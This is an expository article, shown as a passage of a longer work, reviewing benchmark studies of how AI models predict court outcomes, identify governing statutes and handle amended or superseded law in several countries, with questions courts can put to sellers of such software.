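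The gap is much smaller than the one at the European Court of Human Rights, probably for two reasons. The models did poorly even with the judge's facts, so their scores had little room to fall. The evidence lists also came from the judgments, so the judge had already selected and summarised the evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that these summaries lack detail, which makes the facts harder to predict, but a summary can also lean towards the result. Only original case files would show which effect is larger.

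In one of their cases, a landlord claimed 142,082 yuan from a restaurant tenant and said the tenant had still not left by 7 July 2023. The tenant said the restaurant had closed on 31 May and submitted a chat with the landlord's manager to prove it. The judge relied on the same chat to find that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July, and awarded 35,752 yuan. A program that weighed evidence by counting each document in favor of the side that submitted it would get this wrong.

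The models' predictions also depended on the order and number of items of evidence, which should not matter. Liu and colleagues took cases where both sides had evidence and changed only the order in which it appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose everything in 2% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 18% when the defendant's did. The true figure was 17%. GPT-4o's figure hardly changed. Most models were also more likely to predict complete victory for the plaintiff the more the plaintiff's items of evidence outnumbered the defendant's.

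All these models date from 2024, and today's are far stronger. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 newer models differently. Each model received no statutes, questioned a simulated client for up to ten turns, and then wrote a legal memo. GPT-5.5, the best of them, covered 84% of the relevant facts in its memos but handled only 58% of them correctly when judged against the court's findings. The models also tended to base a favourable analysis on the client's unverified story, which is a serious fault in a tool that drafts from one side's papers.

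### Cases that never become judgments

Even a perfect set of case files would leave out people who never stood trial. Chinese prosecutors review cases before they go to court and drop some because the evidence is too weak, some because the conduct is not a crime or the law excludes liability, and some because they judge that a guilty person need not be punished. Courts acquit fewer than one in a thousand of the defendants prosecutors bring to trial. A program trained on judgments therefore has almost no examples of people who were not convicted.

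*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors, covering 190 charges. Seven models had to choose, without retrieval, between prosecution and the three kinds of dropped case. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a macro F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.84 when it predicted charges in CAIL2018. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, compared with 0.78 in CAIL2018, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.54, compared with 0.68.

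The best F1 was 0.83 for spotting weak evidence, but only 0.61 for conduct that was not punishable and 0.58 for cases dropped as a matter of discretion. Prosecutors had used that discretion to drop a case against a driver who had caused a fatal accident, given himself up, compensated the family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified these facts, but treated them as reasons for a lighter sentence and recommended prosecution.

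Scores fell partly because dropped cases are rare. When most cases in the data are prosecutions, the few that a model wrongly labels as dropped can outnumber the cases that really were dropped. On a sample of 100 cases with 25 of each kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.80. The facts also needed editing, so two legal experts deleted sentences that gave away the answer, such as a remark that the evidence was sufficient. But where the facts were too brief to support the prosecutors' decision, the experts added to them, and these additions may also have given away the answer.

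Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, show how training on convictions biases a program towards guilty verdicts. They tested small models on 3,412 real Korean acquittals. A program that earlier researchers had trained partly on invented innocent defendants still found 83% of the acquitted defendants guilty. When Jeong and Lee had a general model, Qwen-2.5-7B, play both a judge and a defence lawyer who raises doubts at each stage of the reasoning, it convicted 17%.

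In a separate test on Chinese cases, adding the defence lawyer cut wrongful convictions from 53% to 11% but raised wrongful acquittals from 4% to 34%. The method mostly moves the threshold for conviction, and how far to move it is a question for the law of evidence.

Many judgments also never reach the public. China published 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and about 5.03 million in 2023, according to 第一财经. The number rose to 9.69 million in 2024 and 10.979 million in 2025, still little more than half the 2020 figure. Since January 2024, court staff have had a national database of judgments on their internal network. A court can therefore train software on judgments that a defence lawyer cannot search.

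Missing judgments can mislead a prediction program when courts publish convictions more often than acquittals, though they would do little harm if they were a random sample. Suppose courts try 800 defendants, convict 760 and acquit 40, a conviction rate of 95%. They publish 60% of the convictions but only 25% of the acquittals. The public database then holds 456 convictions and 10 acquittals, and a program trained on it would estimate the conviction rate at 97.9%.

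In the published cases, a defendant awaiting trial seems to have a 2% chance of acquittal, when the real chance is 5%. The error is much larger for someone the police have just sent to the prosecutor, because only 76% of that group end up convicted. A program that always answers "guilty" is right in 97.9% of the published cases. Collecting twice as many judgments would not help if the courts kept publishing at the same rates. A court that knew the publication rates for convictions and acquittals could correct the overall figure, but it would still not know what the 30 unpublished acquittals were about.

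### What to ask the seller

Medvedeva and McBride's checklist for developers starts with who will use the program and at what stage of a case. A court or law firm that is thinking of buying one can put similar questions to the seller:

- Which documents will the user have at that moment, and did the test use only those? If the seller has no such test, the court can run the program on some of its own closed files after taking out the judgments.
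- Are the test cases more recent than the training cases? With a large language model, they should also be more recent than the model's own training data, because it may have read the published judgments. Medvedeva and McBride's preferred test is to run the program on pending cases and wait for the rulings.
- How well does a program do if it sees only the giveaway phrases? If it comes close to the full program, the advertised score shows very little.
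- Does the answer change when the defendant's evidence comes before the plaintiff's, or when one side's evidence is split into more items?
- Which cases are missing, including dropped prosecutions, settlements and unpublished judgments? The seller should give the error rate for each outcome separately, next to the score of a program that always gives the commonest answer.
- Do the newer training data include judgments that courts wrote with the help of the same software? If so, the program is partly learning from its own output.

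## Finding the article that governs the case

After settling the facts, a judge must find the article that governs them. In the bicycle case, a German judge barely notices doing this, because everyone trained in criminal law knows section 242. Software can classify the case by picking from a fixed list of articles, have a model recall the article from its training, or search a database of statutes and pass the results to a model.

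### Picking from a list

A classifier trained on decided cases turns the text of a new case into numbers and computes a score for every article on its list. It predicts every article that scores above a set threshold, so it can assign two articles to a case about a riot in which someone dies. The classifier cannot invent an article, but it also cannot find any of the many articles that such lists omit.

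Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROSLEX*, kept seven of the 512 sections of the Indian Penal Code. India is largely a common-law country, but its criminal law is codified, and parliament has since replaced the code they used. They chose sections that were important, had many cases and differed clearly from one another, though the last criterion removed some of the hardest distinctions.

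Section 302 punished murder with death or life imprisonment. Section 304 covered killings that fell short of murder and allowed shorter terms. In one of the dataset's real cases, three men carrying axes and a plough tried to cross a farmer's land in 1999. He stopped them, they attacked him, and he died. The experts labelled this murder and rioting. But under the code, a killing in a sudden fight, without premeditation, cruelty or unfair advantage, was not murder. An account of such a killing could include the same axes, head wounds and journey to hospital, and differ only in a few words about how the fight began. A program that scores the whole text can easily miss those words. Adhikary and colleagues collected cases under section 302 but not section 304, so their programs never had to choose between the two.

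According to Adhikary and colleagues, other researchers have worked directly on offences that are easily confused. Some built the elements of each offence into the program, while others steered it towards the few phrases in which two similar articles differ.

Rare offences cause a different problem because the program has too few examples to learn from. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) sampled 14,325 Taiwanese criminal judgments from more than 700 categories of offence, only 107 of which had ten cases or more.

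### Answering from memory

A large language model doesn't need a list of articles to choose from. Given the facts, it writes "Article 264" as it writes any other phrase, by continuing the text in a way that its training makes likely. It will usually get an article right if thousands of judgments quote it, but it may get the number or content of an obscure article wrong.

In *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on all 306 Chinese national statutes. They showed each model the wording of a provision and asked for its number, with no database to search. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, naming the right article 58.8% of the time. Chinese judgments often cite a paragraph within an article, and at that level the models' average accuracy was only about a third as high. When the models instead had to recite a provision from its number, even DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest,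 mixed in text from other articles, changed words in ways that altered the legal meaning, and sometimes made up provisions.

A model that can recall the code may still fail to find the right part of it. Xu and colleagues also gave the models the facts of 254 guiding cases and a question about each, with no statutes in the prompt. Doubao-1.5-Pro ranked seventh out of ten on this task. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

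Chen, Yeh and colleagues also withheld the statutes when they tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwanese official exams. All 13 models got the same 290 questions wrong. Those questions came from 149 statutes, most of them little known, such as the act that organises the National Palace Museum.

One of the 290 concerned the Civil Code and shows how a special rule can displace a general one. A widowed parent gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other the same sum to open a shop, then dies, leaving 3 million. Children inherit equally, and 11 of the 13 models awarded the son who studied abroad half of the 3 million. But Article 1173 treats a gift for starting a business, though not one for study, as an advance on the inheritance. The shop money is therefore added back to the estate, making 4.5 million,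 or 2.25 million for each son. The son who studied abroad receives 2.25 million from the estate, and the son who opened the shop receives 0.75 million because he has already had 1.5 million. The 11 models presumably applied only the general rule because it already gave an answer.

Models classify cases much more accurately when the prompt lists the possible categories. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested models on sorting 2,820 Chinese civil cases into 282 official categories. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 with the categories in the prompt and 0.34 without them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Some of the drop occurred because answers had to use the official term. Also, 282 categories fit easily into a prompt, but all of a country's law does not.

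### Searching a database

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, describe a statute search in detail. They took 81 German exam cases in public law, which covers disputes with the state, and built a database of 113,362 federal and Bavarian provisions. The basic search has four steps:

1. A model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rewrites the case as three to five legal concepts or questions. This matters because people describe events in everyday words and codes use abstract ones. "Cut the lock and rode home" has little in common with "movable property".
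2. For each question, the program runs two searches. One looks for shared words, and the other compares meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers.
3. The program merges the two rankings. A provision earns 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each list. One that comes first in one list and third in the other gets 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. One that comes first in one list and is missing from the other gets only 0.016. The program then merges the results for the different questions in the same way.
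4. The ten best passages go to the model along with the facts.

The rewriting step tripled the share of needed provisions that appeared in the top fifty results, compared with searching for the raw case text, but the share was still low. Across the different versions of the search, the top ten contained between 3.5% and 9.6% of the provisions that the official solutions cited, and the top fifty contained between 8.5% and 23.9%. The solutions cite 52 provisions on average, from about 12 statutes, so even a perfect top ten would contain less than a fifth of them. A perfect top fifty would contain nearly all of them, so the low figure there is mostly due to the search itself.

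Better search results made little difference to the answers. Without any statutes in the prompt, 32 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5, scored between 5 and 76 points out of 100. When Zubaer and colleagues added search results for seven of them, the largest gain was 4.1 points, and three of the seven did not improve significantly with any version of the search. Scores rose by only 2 to 6 points when the researchers gave the models the provisions cited in the official solution. The models that could recite statutes most exactly also wrote the best answers, though stronger models may be better at both.

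Search is also harder when a rule is spread over several provisions. In Germany, prosecutors normally need the owner's request before they can pursue the theft of something of minor value. This rule is in section 248a, separate from the theft article, and it mentions neither bicycles nor locks. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to follow the references that articles make to one another. The program searches the 725 articles of the Japanese Civil Code used in a legal computing competition, takes the top ten and adds every article they cite, which typically brings the list to between 11 and 17.

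This would miss section 248a, however, because that section refers to the theft article, which does not refer back to it. A program would have to follow references in both directions, which would make the list much longer. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), from the same competition, therefore gives discarding irrelevant articles the same importance as finding relevant ones.

### Why a code should make this easier

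Liu Zhuang, who studied the Shenzhen system, thinks written law makes the search easier. He told 第一财经 that the reasons in a Chinese judgment cannot include past cases, so the model has less to look for. He overstates this, since a court must respond when a party relies on a guiding case, but a judgment still has to rest on articles. He also believes that models almost never invent provisions when they retrieve the law, and said that many judges who had used the system reported the same.

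The argument is well founded. On any given day, the articles in force form a finite list, and each has a number and an official text. Where precedent is the main authority, the rule may be in one paragraph of a long judgment, and no official list identifies such paragraphs. Results from the Japanese bar exam also support the argument, although Japan has a code too. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked essays by models including o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for false statements of the law, and found them in 14.8% of the mentions of statutes and 66.9% of the mentions of precedents. All the models made fewer such errors when the prompt included the text of the law.

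Still, a finite list can be very long, and it is complete only if the database holds every relevant source of law. In the German exam cases, 38.7% of the provisions in the solutions came from state law, which the federal database does not contain. A search of federal law alone could have found at most 54.2% of what the solutions cited. In China, a search limited to statutes would return the theft article but not the sums that decide the penalty, which are in a judicial interpretation.

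Liu was talking about models that look the law up, so many of the low scores in this field have little bearing on his claim. Xu and colleagues' 58.8%, the Taiwanese exam failures and the traffic cases below all come from tests in which models had no statute text.

### Nine steps in a traffic case

Chen, Li and colleagues followed 1,000 Chinese traffic accident claims through nine steps, from filing to judgment. Such a claim draws on several articles. Article 1165 of the Civil Code makes a person at fault liable, Article 1179 lists the losses an injured person can recover, and Article 1213 determines whether the insurer or the driver pays first. At each step, the model received the correct results of the earlier steps but never the text of the statutes. These are Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the 394 simplest cases.

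| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Category of case | 0.982 |
| Points in dispute | 0.684 |
| Relevant facts | 0.917 |
| Statutes that apply | 0.689 |
| Articles that apply | 0.535 |
| Reasons | 0.919 |
| Sums of money | 0.820 |
| Ruling | 0.693 |
| Court that would hear an appeal | 0.669 |

Finding the articles was Gemini 3 Pro's weakest step, but its F1 score of 0.535 was still the highest of the ten models. Kimi-K2 came second with 0.427, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.355 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.051. F1 falls when a model omits an article the court cited or adds one the court did not cite, so a score of 0.535 does not mean that Gemini chose the wrong law in half the cases. On the 212 most complex cases, its score dropped to 0.223.

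The researchers multiplied the nine scores to score the whole chain. The product is 0.42 after the first four steps. The article step, with a score of 0.535, cuts it to 0.23, and the last four steps bring it to about 0.079. If the model had found the articles perfectly and everything else had stayed the same, the product would be about 0.148. With a perfect score for the statutes too, it would be about 0.215. Perfecting the article step would help more than perfecting any other single step, but most of the loss would remain.

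The 7.9% is only an index, not the share of cases that the model would get entirely right. Multiplying the success rates gives the share of cases that pass every step only if the steps fail independently. Suppose two steps each succeed in half of all cases. If they succeed in the same cases, half of the cases pass both steps. If they are independent, a quarter pass, and if one succeeds exactly where the other fails, none do. Hard cases probably cause trouble at several steps at once, which would make the true share higher than the product. Some of the scores are also not success rates. The 0.919 for reasons mainly measures how similar the model's text was to the judge's, and a very similar text can still reach the wrong conclusion.

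Chen, Li and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Instruct without correcting their inputs, so each mistake carried over to the next step. A case dropped out as soon as the model scored zero at any step. Among the cases that reached the last step, the average product of the scores was 7.22% for Gemini and 5.12% for Qwen. These averages are close to the 7.9% but exclude every case that had already dropped out, so the averages for all cases would be lower.

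In this second test, the models rarely failed first at finding the articles. Only 1.6% of Gemini's first failures came at that step, compared with 50.6% at the points in dispute. One reason is that a model that finds half of the right articles scores above zero and moves on to the next step, whereas a judge who based a judgment on half of the right articles might have applied the wrong rule. The test also covers only one kind of dispute, and better models have since replaced both of those tested.

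### Invented articles and wrong articles

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of legal errors by AI systems, gives two examples that show why some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. In one, a model cites Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. In the other, a model cites Article 1062 as the rule on a married couple's joint debts. Article 1062 exists, but it covers their joint property.

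A program can catch both errors by extracting the name of the law and the article number and looking them up. If the database has no such article, the program marks the citation as false. If the article exists, the program can show its text next to the model's description, and the judge will see that one concerns property and the other debts. Courts have no good reason to skip this check, since it needs no legal judgment and takes almost no time. A careful version also checks the paragraph number, which *LexAgentHallu* lists as a separate source of error.

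Some models invent articles far more often than others. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on court decisions from Thailand, where statute is also the main source of law. They counted a citation as invented if the law did not exist or had no such section. Chen, Yeh and colleagues gave models only the facts of 535 Taiwanese criminal cases and asked them to name the statutes that applied. The table shows the share of citations in each test that were invented.

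| Country | Model | Access to the law | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 24.1% |
| Taiwan | GPT-5 | None | 15.5% |
| Taiwan | GPT-5.2 | None | 12.3% |
| Thailand | Claude Fable 5.1 | None | 0 of 6,157 |
| Thailand | Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.2% |
| Thailand | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | None | 53.0% |
| Thailand | Qwen3-8B | Search tool, never used | 19.2% |
| Thailand | 13 commercial models | Search tool | At or near zero |

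The two countries' figures are not strictly comparable because the questions and the counting differ. But the Thai results support Liu's claim about invention, and the results for the best models go further, since those models hardly invent anything even from memory. His claim fails for models that do not use the search they are given. Qwen3-8B and three others never called the tool, and their scores fell slightly when they had it. Courts may prefer a small model that runs on their own computers because case files are confidential. A court that buys such a system should check its logs to see whether it searches.

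Finding the right article remains harder. In the Thai test, when the commercial models had to search for the relevant sections themselves, their F1 scores against the sections the court relied on were between 0.46 and 0.66. They found 69% to 88% of the court's sections but added many others. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues put the court's sections in the prompt, the scores rose to between 0.86 and 0.92.

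The extra sections are often harmless, because a court cites only what it needs and most of the additions came from the same statutes. On the Thai bar's 10-point marking scheme, the five strongest models scored at most 0.4 points lower when they had to search for the sections than when they were given them. So retrieval now works quite well for the best models, at least when the database contains the law as worded at the time, as this one did. Missed sections are more worrying, because a model that misses one in five may have missed the special rule that changes the result, like the one about the shop money.

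Chen, Yeh and colleagues found a more extreme form of the same weakness in models working without retrieval. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70.2% of citations were to real provisions that did not apply, and only 5.7% were correct. The count was probably too strict, because the researchers extracted citations down to the paragraph and item, so an error at that level may have counted as a wrong article. The same model predicted the prison term to within three months in half of the cases, which would be hard to do if it had nearly always picked the wrong offence.

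A database lookup does not catch a real article that is quoted correctly but does not govern the case. Suppose the court believes the man who meant to return the bicycle, and the draft convicts him under section 242. The section exists and the quotation is exact, so the draft passes every automatic check. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether the cited authority supports the claim, and this draft would fail that test. The test requires legal judgment, either from a person or from another model that may make the same mistake.

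Software can help the judge by listing the closest alternative articles and the element that separates each of them from the one it chose. In the bicycle case, it would show section 248b beside section 242, along with the question of whether the man meant to keep the bicycle.

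## Applying the version of the law in force

Software can find the right article but apply the wrong version of its wording. Until April 1998, section 242 covered only thieves who wanted the property for themselves. It now also covers those who take it for someone else. Changes like this are common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions against the law of September 2026, and 51% cited at least one provision that parliament had since amended or repealed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share was 67%. A court therefore has to establish the version in force, meaning the wording that governs a case given its dates.

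### Which date counts

Courts normally apply the law that was in force when the decisive event happened, even if it has changed by the time they rule. Otherwise a legislature could make people liable for something that was lawful when they did it. The difficulty is identifying the decisive event.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant who receives a termination notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email ten days later because moving out would cause hardship. Section 574b of the Civil Code used to require a signed letter for this objection, but since 1 January 2025 text form has been enough, so the email is valid. The same email sent in December 2024 would not have met the requirement. The date of the objection determines which version applies, even if the tenant signed the lease in 2009 and the hearing takes place in 2026.

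A new law often comes with transitional rules that settle how it affects earlier events. China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law, the Succession Law and several other statutes on 1 January 2021, and the Supreme People's Court issued a judicial interpretation on the change. Disputes about earlier events generally stay under the old statutes. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 judgment about a guarantee given in 2016, to which the older law may still apply. If a contract was signed before 2021 but still being carried out afterwards, the Code governs the later performance, so one contract can fall under two laws.

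The Code can also apply to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law or to protect people's rights better. Suppose a widow died in 2019 without a will, and her only relative was the son of her late brother. Under the Succession Law, which was in force when she died, a nephew could not take his dead father's place as heir. Article 1128 of the Code allows it, and the court's interpretation extends that article to earlier deaths where nobody else can inherit, unless the estate was settled before 2021. A program that picks the law by the date of death would wrongly predict that the nephew gets nothing.

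Common-law courts also have to identify the version of a statute in force. For rules that come from judgments, they have to check whether a later court has overruled the judgment, and no legislature publishes a date for that.

### The milder of two laws

Criminal courts also apply a new law to earlier acts if it is milder, but not if it is harsher. Under section 2 of the German Criminal Code, the penalty depends on the law at the time of the act, but if that law changes before the judgment, the court must apply the mildest version. Article 12 of China's Criminal Law also applies the law at the time of the act, unless the present law punishes the act less severely or no longer treats it as a crime.

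A database that filters by the date of the act can return the wrong version of the law. Until the end of March 2024, anyone carrying 20 grams of cannabis in Germany risked up to five years in prison. Since 1 April 2024, adults may carry up to 25 grams. Suppose police caught an adult with 20 grams in January 2024 and the trial took place in June. The filter would return the old drug law, and the draft judgment would quote it correctly but propose a conviction, even though the judge would have to acquit under the new law.

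Filtering by the date of the judgment does not solve the problem either. Suppose an offence carried up to five years in prison when the defendant committed it. Parliament then lowered the maximum to three years, and raised it to seven before the trial. Filtering by the date of the offence returns the five-year version, and filtering by the date of the judgment returns the seven-year version. A German court must apply the three-year version, which was in force on neither date.

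Which version is milder sometimes depends on the defendant. A range of three months to ten years has a lower minimum than a range of six months to five years, but a higher maximum. The first range is milder for a bicycle thief who deserves the minimum, but harsher for the head of a gang who deserves seven years. German courts therefore work out the case under each version and compare the results for the particular defendant. Laws that parliament meant to last only for a limited time, such as emergency rules, are an exception. They still apply to acts committed while they were in force, even if the law is milder by the time of the trial.

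### 312 German questions

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair tested how well models handle amended provisions of German federal law. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions, so they used buzer.de, a private website that keeps dated versions. They took provisions from six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then wrote case questions whose answers were meant to depend on which version applied. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked 697 of these questions and kept 312. They rejected the others for reasons such as legal errors or because both versions led to the same result.

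The questions are of three types:

- 115 need a version that took effect after 1 November 2024, later than the training data of the models tested on them. The tenant's email is one of these.
- 113 need an older version of a single provision. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The law has allowed this only since August 2017.
- 84 need several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one, an auditor's careless work in 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, and the cap is now €1.5 million.

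The researchers compared four settings. In one, the model had no sources, and in another it could search the web. In the other two, it received provisions from a database filtered to the versions valid on the date in the question. Gemini 3 Flash Preview marked each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version it applied. A legal expert also marked 192 answers, and the two sets of marks agreed closely, though less so on the choice of provisions. The table shows the percentage of answers with full marks for the outcome.

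| Law needed | Model | No sources | Web search | Date filter, similarity search | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| New version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| Old version, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Old version, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Old version, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
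| Old version, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Old version, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| Old version, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

All of these models now have stronger successors, but a newer model only moves the date after which it knows no amendments.

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of them right. Models without sources often did worse because the questions are built so that the wrong version of the law gives the wrong answer. On the new-law questions, ChatGPT-5.1 still reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but its reasoning was much weaker. Prior and colleagues write that reasoning on these questions fell to 0% without sources, but that figure counts only answers with full marks. Mean scores for reasoning and version were about 0.2 for ChatGPT-5.1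 and 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so many answers must have been partly right. With the date filter, about half of the answers earned full marks for reasoning.

The test may also have been a little unfair to models without sources. The prompt instructed them to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to refuse if the information was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 new-law questions, and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none. Refusals score badly in the test, although a judge would prefer one to a confident answer based on a repealed rule.

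### How the date filter works

A pattern-matching rule finds the date in the question, and the program discards every version of a provision that was not valid on that date. The model then identifies the statute that seems relevant. One system compares the question with the remaining provisions by meaning and retrieves the six closest passages. In the other, the model chooses provisions from the statute's table of contents. Both systems then give the model the full text of the chosen provisions.

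The two systems' scores did not differ significantly on the new-law questions. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially, though they do not give a figure. Retrieving the wording in force at the relevant time apparently mattered more than the search method.

Web search was less reliable, especially for older law. The researchers split the questions that need an old version at 30 October 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the more recent half. In the other settings the gap was 0.04 to 0.06 and could have been due to chance. Prior and colleagues attribute the difference to search engines, which favour recent pages and so tend to return the current wording. For the blood test of March 2017, a web search would probably return the rule that took effect that August.

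The questions also suit a date filter unusually well. Each has a date that points to the right version, whereas a real file on the tenant would contain the dates of the lease, the notice, the objection and perhaps twenty letters. The Criminal Code is not among the six statutes, so the milder-law rule could hardly have affected the results. Because the researchers built each question around the version valid on its date, the test does not cover new law that applies retroactively, as in the nephew's case.

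### Models prefer the newer law

Huang and colleagues tested whether models can tell from the facts which version of the law applies. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the Civil Code in half of them and an older statute in the other half. The models received the plaintiff's claims and the facts stated in the judgment, but no statute text, and had to name the laws that applied. The score is the number of laws that both the model and the court named, in the same version, divided by the number that either named. If the court cited two old laws and the model names one of them plus one other, the score is one third.

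The table shows scores averaged over four samples of 100 cases of each kind. The first three models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The last two are newer, and the table uses the setting at which they did best on old-law cases.

| Model | Old law governs | Civil Code governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.701 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.410 | 0.682 |
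| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.323 | 0.717 |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never chose the older law. Across the nine models in the main test, between 69% and 94% of the errors were citations of the Civil Code where an older statute governed. Someone who tested such a model only on recent events would think it was good at choosing the right version.

The models did better when Huang and colleagues tested their knowledge of the law directly. They identified whether each of 50 provisions came from the Civil Code or its predecessor with at least 88% accuracy. They also answered more than 80% of 16 questions about the transitional rules correctly, although that is a small test. In deciding cases, they mostly failed to check which version applied. A reminder in the prompt to consider when the events happened and whether a law applies retroactively raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.237 to 0.416 and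 Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.135 to 0.474, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.113 with the same reminder.

A reminder is easy to add, so a court should include one. But Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on old-law cases, where a model would also score higher if it simply applied the old statutes more often. Results from newer models give some reason to suspect such a shift. When reasoning was changed from off to medium, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.124 to 0.410 on old-law cases but fell from 0.788 to 0.682 on Civil Code cases.

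### What the wrong wording costs

Using the wrong version of a statute does not always change the answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested this with 13 models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Each model received the sections that the court had relied on, once in the wording in force on the day of the decision and once in the current wording. On the Thai bar's 10-point scale, the current wording lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points for amended sections. Repealed sections have no current wording, so the models received no text for them, and scores fell by 0.79 points. The scores of Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, fell further, by 0.45 points for amended sections and 1.35 for repealed ones, presumably because it makes better use of the text it receives.

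The average for amended sections combines two different groups. In 428 cases, the amendment changed the rule that decided the question, and the loss was 0.45 points. In the other 331, it changed only the phrasing, such as replacing "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property at divorce, and the loss was zero. The number of changed words does not reliably show whether the rule changed. One amendment to the Thai Bankruptcy Act mainly replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", yet it took away a buyer's protection.

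Applying the wrong version of a law hardly affects a model's citation score. Where the rule had changed, citation F1 fell by only 0.04 because the model still named the right section. In one example, a woman died leaving only a sister, who claimed the dead woman's social security payment. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the section did not list siblings as heirs. Lawmakers added them in 2015. A model that reads today's text cites the same section as the court but awards the sister the money.

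Most tests of legal AI would not detect a model applying the wrong version of a statute. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 tests from 19 jurisdictions. In 44, the reference answers cite statutes, but only ten date every question and nine record which version the answer relies on. They conclude that none grades a model on whether it uses the right version. That seems too strict, because Prior and colleagues mark the version separately and Huang and colleagues' score depends on it, but it is true of the older tests, including CAIL2018.

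For simplicity, the Thai benchmark uses the version of the law in force on the day of the decision rather than the day of the events. The two versions can differ if the law changed while a case was waiting for trial, and a criminal court would then have to compare them.

### Testing a program on an amended article

Huang and colleagues had thousands of judgments to compare with because courts had been applying the Civil Code for years. In the first weeks after an amendment, there are no judgments applying the new text. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) address this problem with metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when nobody knows the correct output for a given input. The engineers change the input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should.

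LawShift divides an article of criminal law into six components: who acts, what they do, what they do it to, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions (such as intention) and the sentence. An amendment can widen or narrow the article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Combining these possibilities gives 31 types of revision.

Suppose parliament amended the theft article so that it covered only property secured by a lock. A man who cut a lock to take a bicycle should still be guilty of theft, and a man who took an unlocked bicycle should not. A program passes the first test if its answer stays the same after the amendment, and the second if its answer changes. Evaluators can write both tests before any court has applied the new article.

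Han and colleagues tested five systems, ranging from older neural networks to large language models. The systems were reliable when a revision of the law should have left the result unchanged, but performed poorly when it should have changed the result. Large language models adapted better than the others only when the revision changed the sentence. All the systems handled explicit changes better than the same changes in indirect wording, so Han and colleagues suspect that the systems match keywords. A system that does this might detect an amendment that names bicycles but miss one about "vehicles moved by muscle power".

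Anyone who uses this method should report results for the two kinds of test separately. A program that ignores the article passes every test in which the answer should stay the same, so a good average across both kinds can hide a complete failure to respond to the new law.

### When the training data ages

Updating a database of statutes does not change a classifier that learned only from old judgments. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how the performance of such classifiers changes over time, using about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008 to 2013, 2014 to 2021, and 2022 to 2026, the years of the full-scale Russian invasion. Four language classifiers, all far smaller than today's large language models, read the facts section of each judgment and predicted whether the court had granted the claim, granted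 it in part or rejected it.

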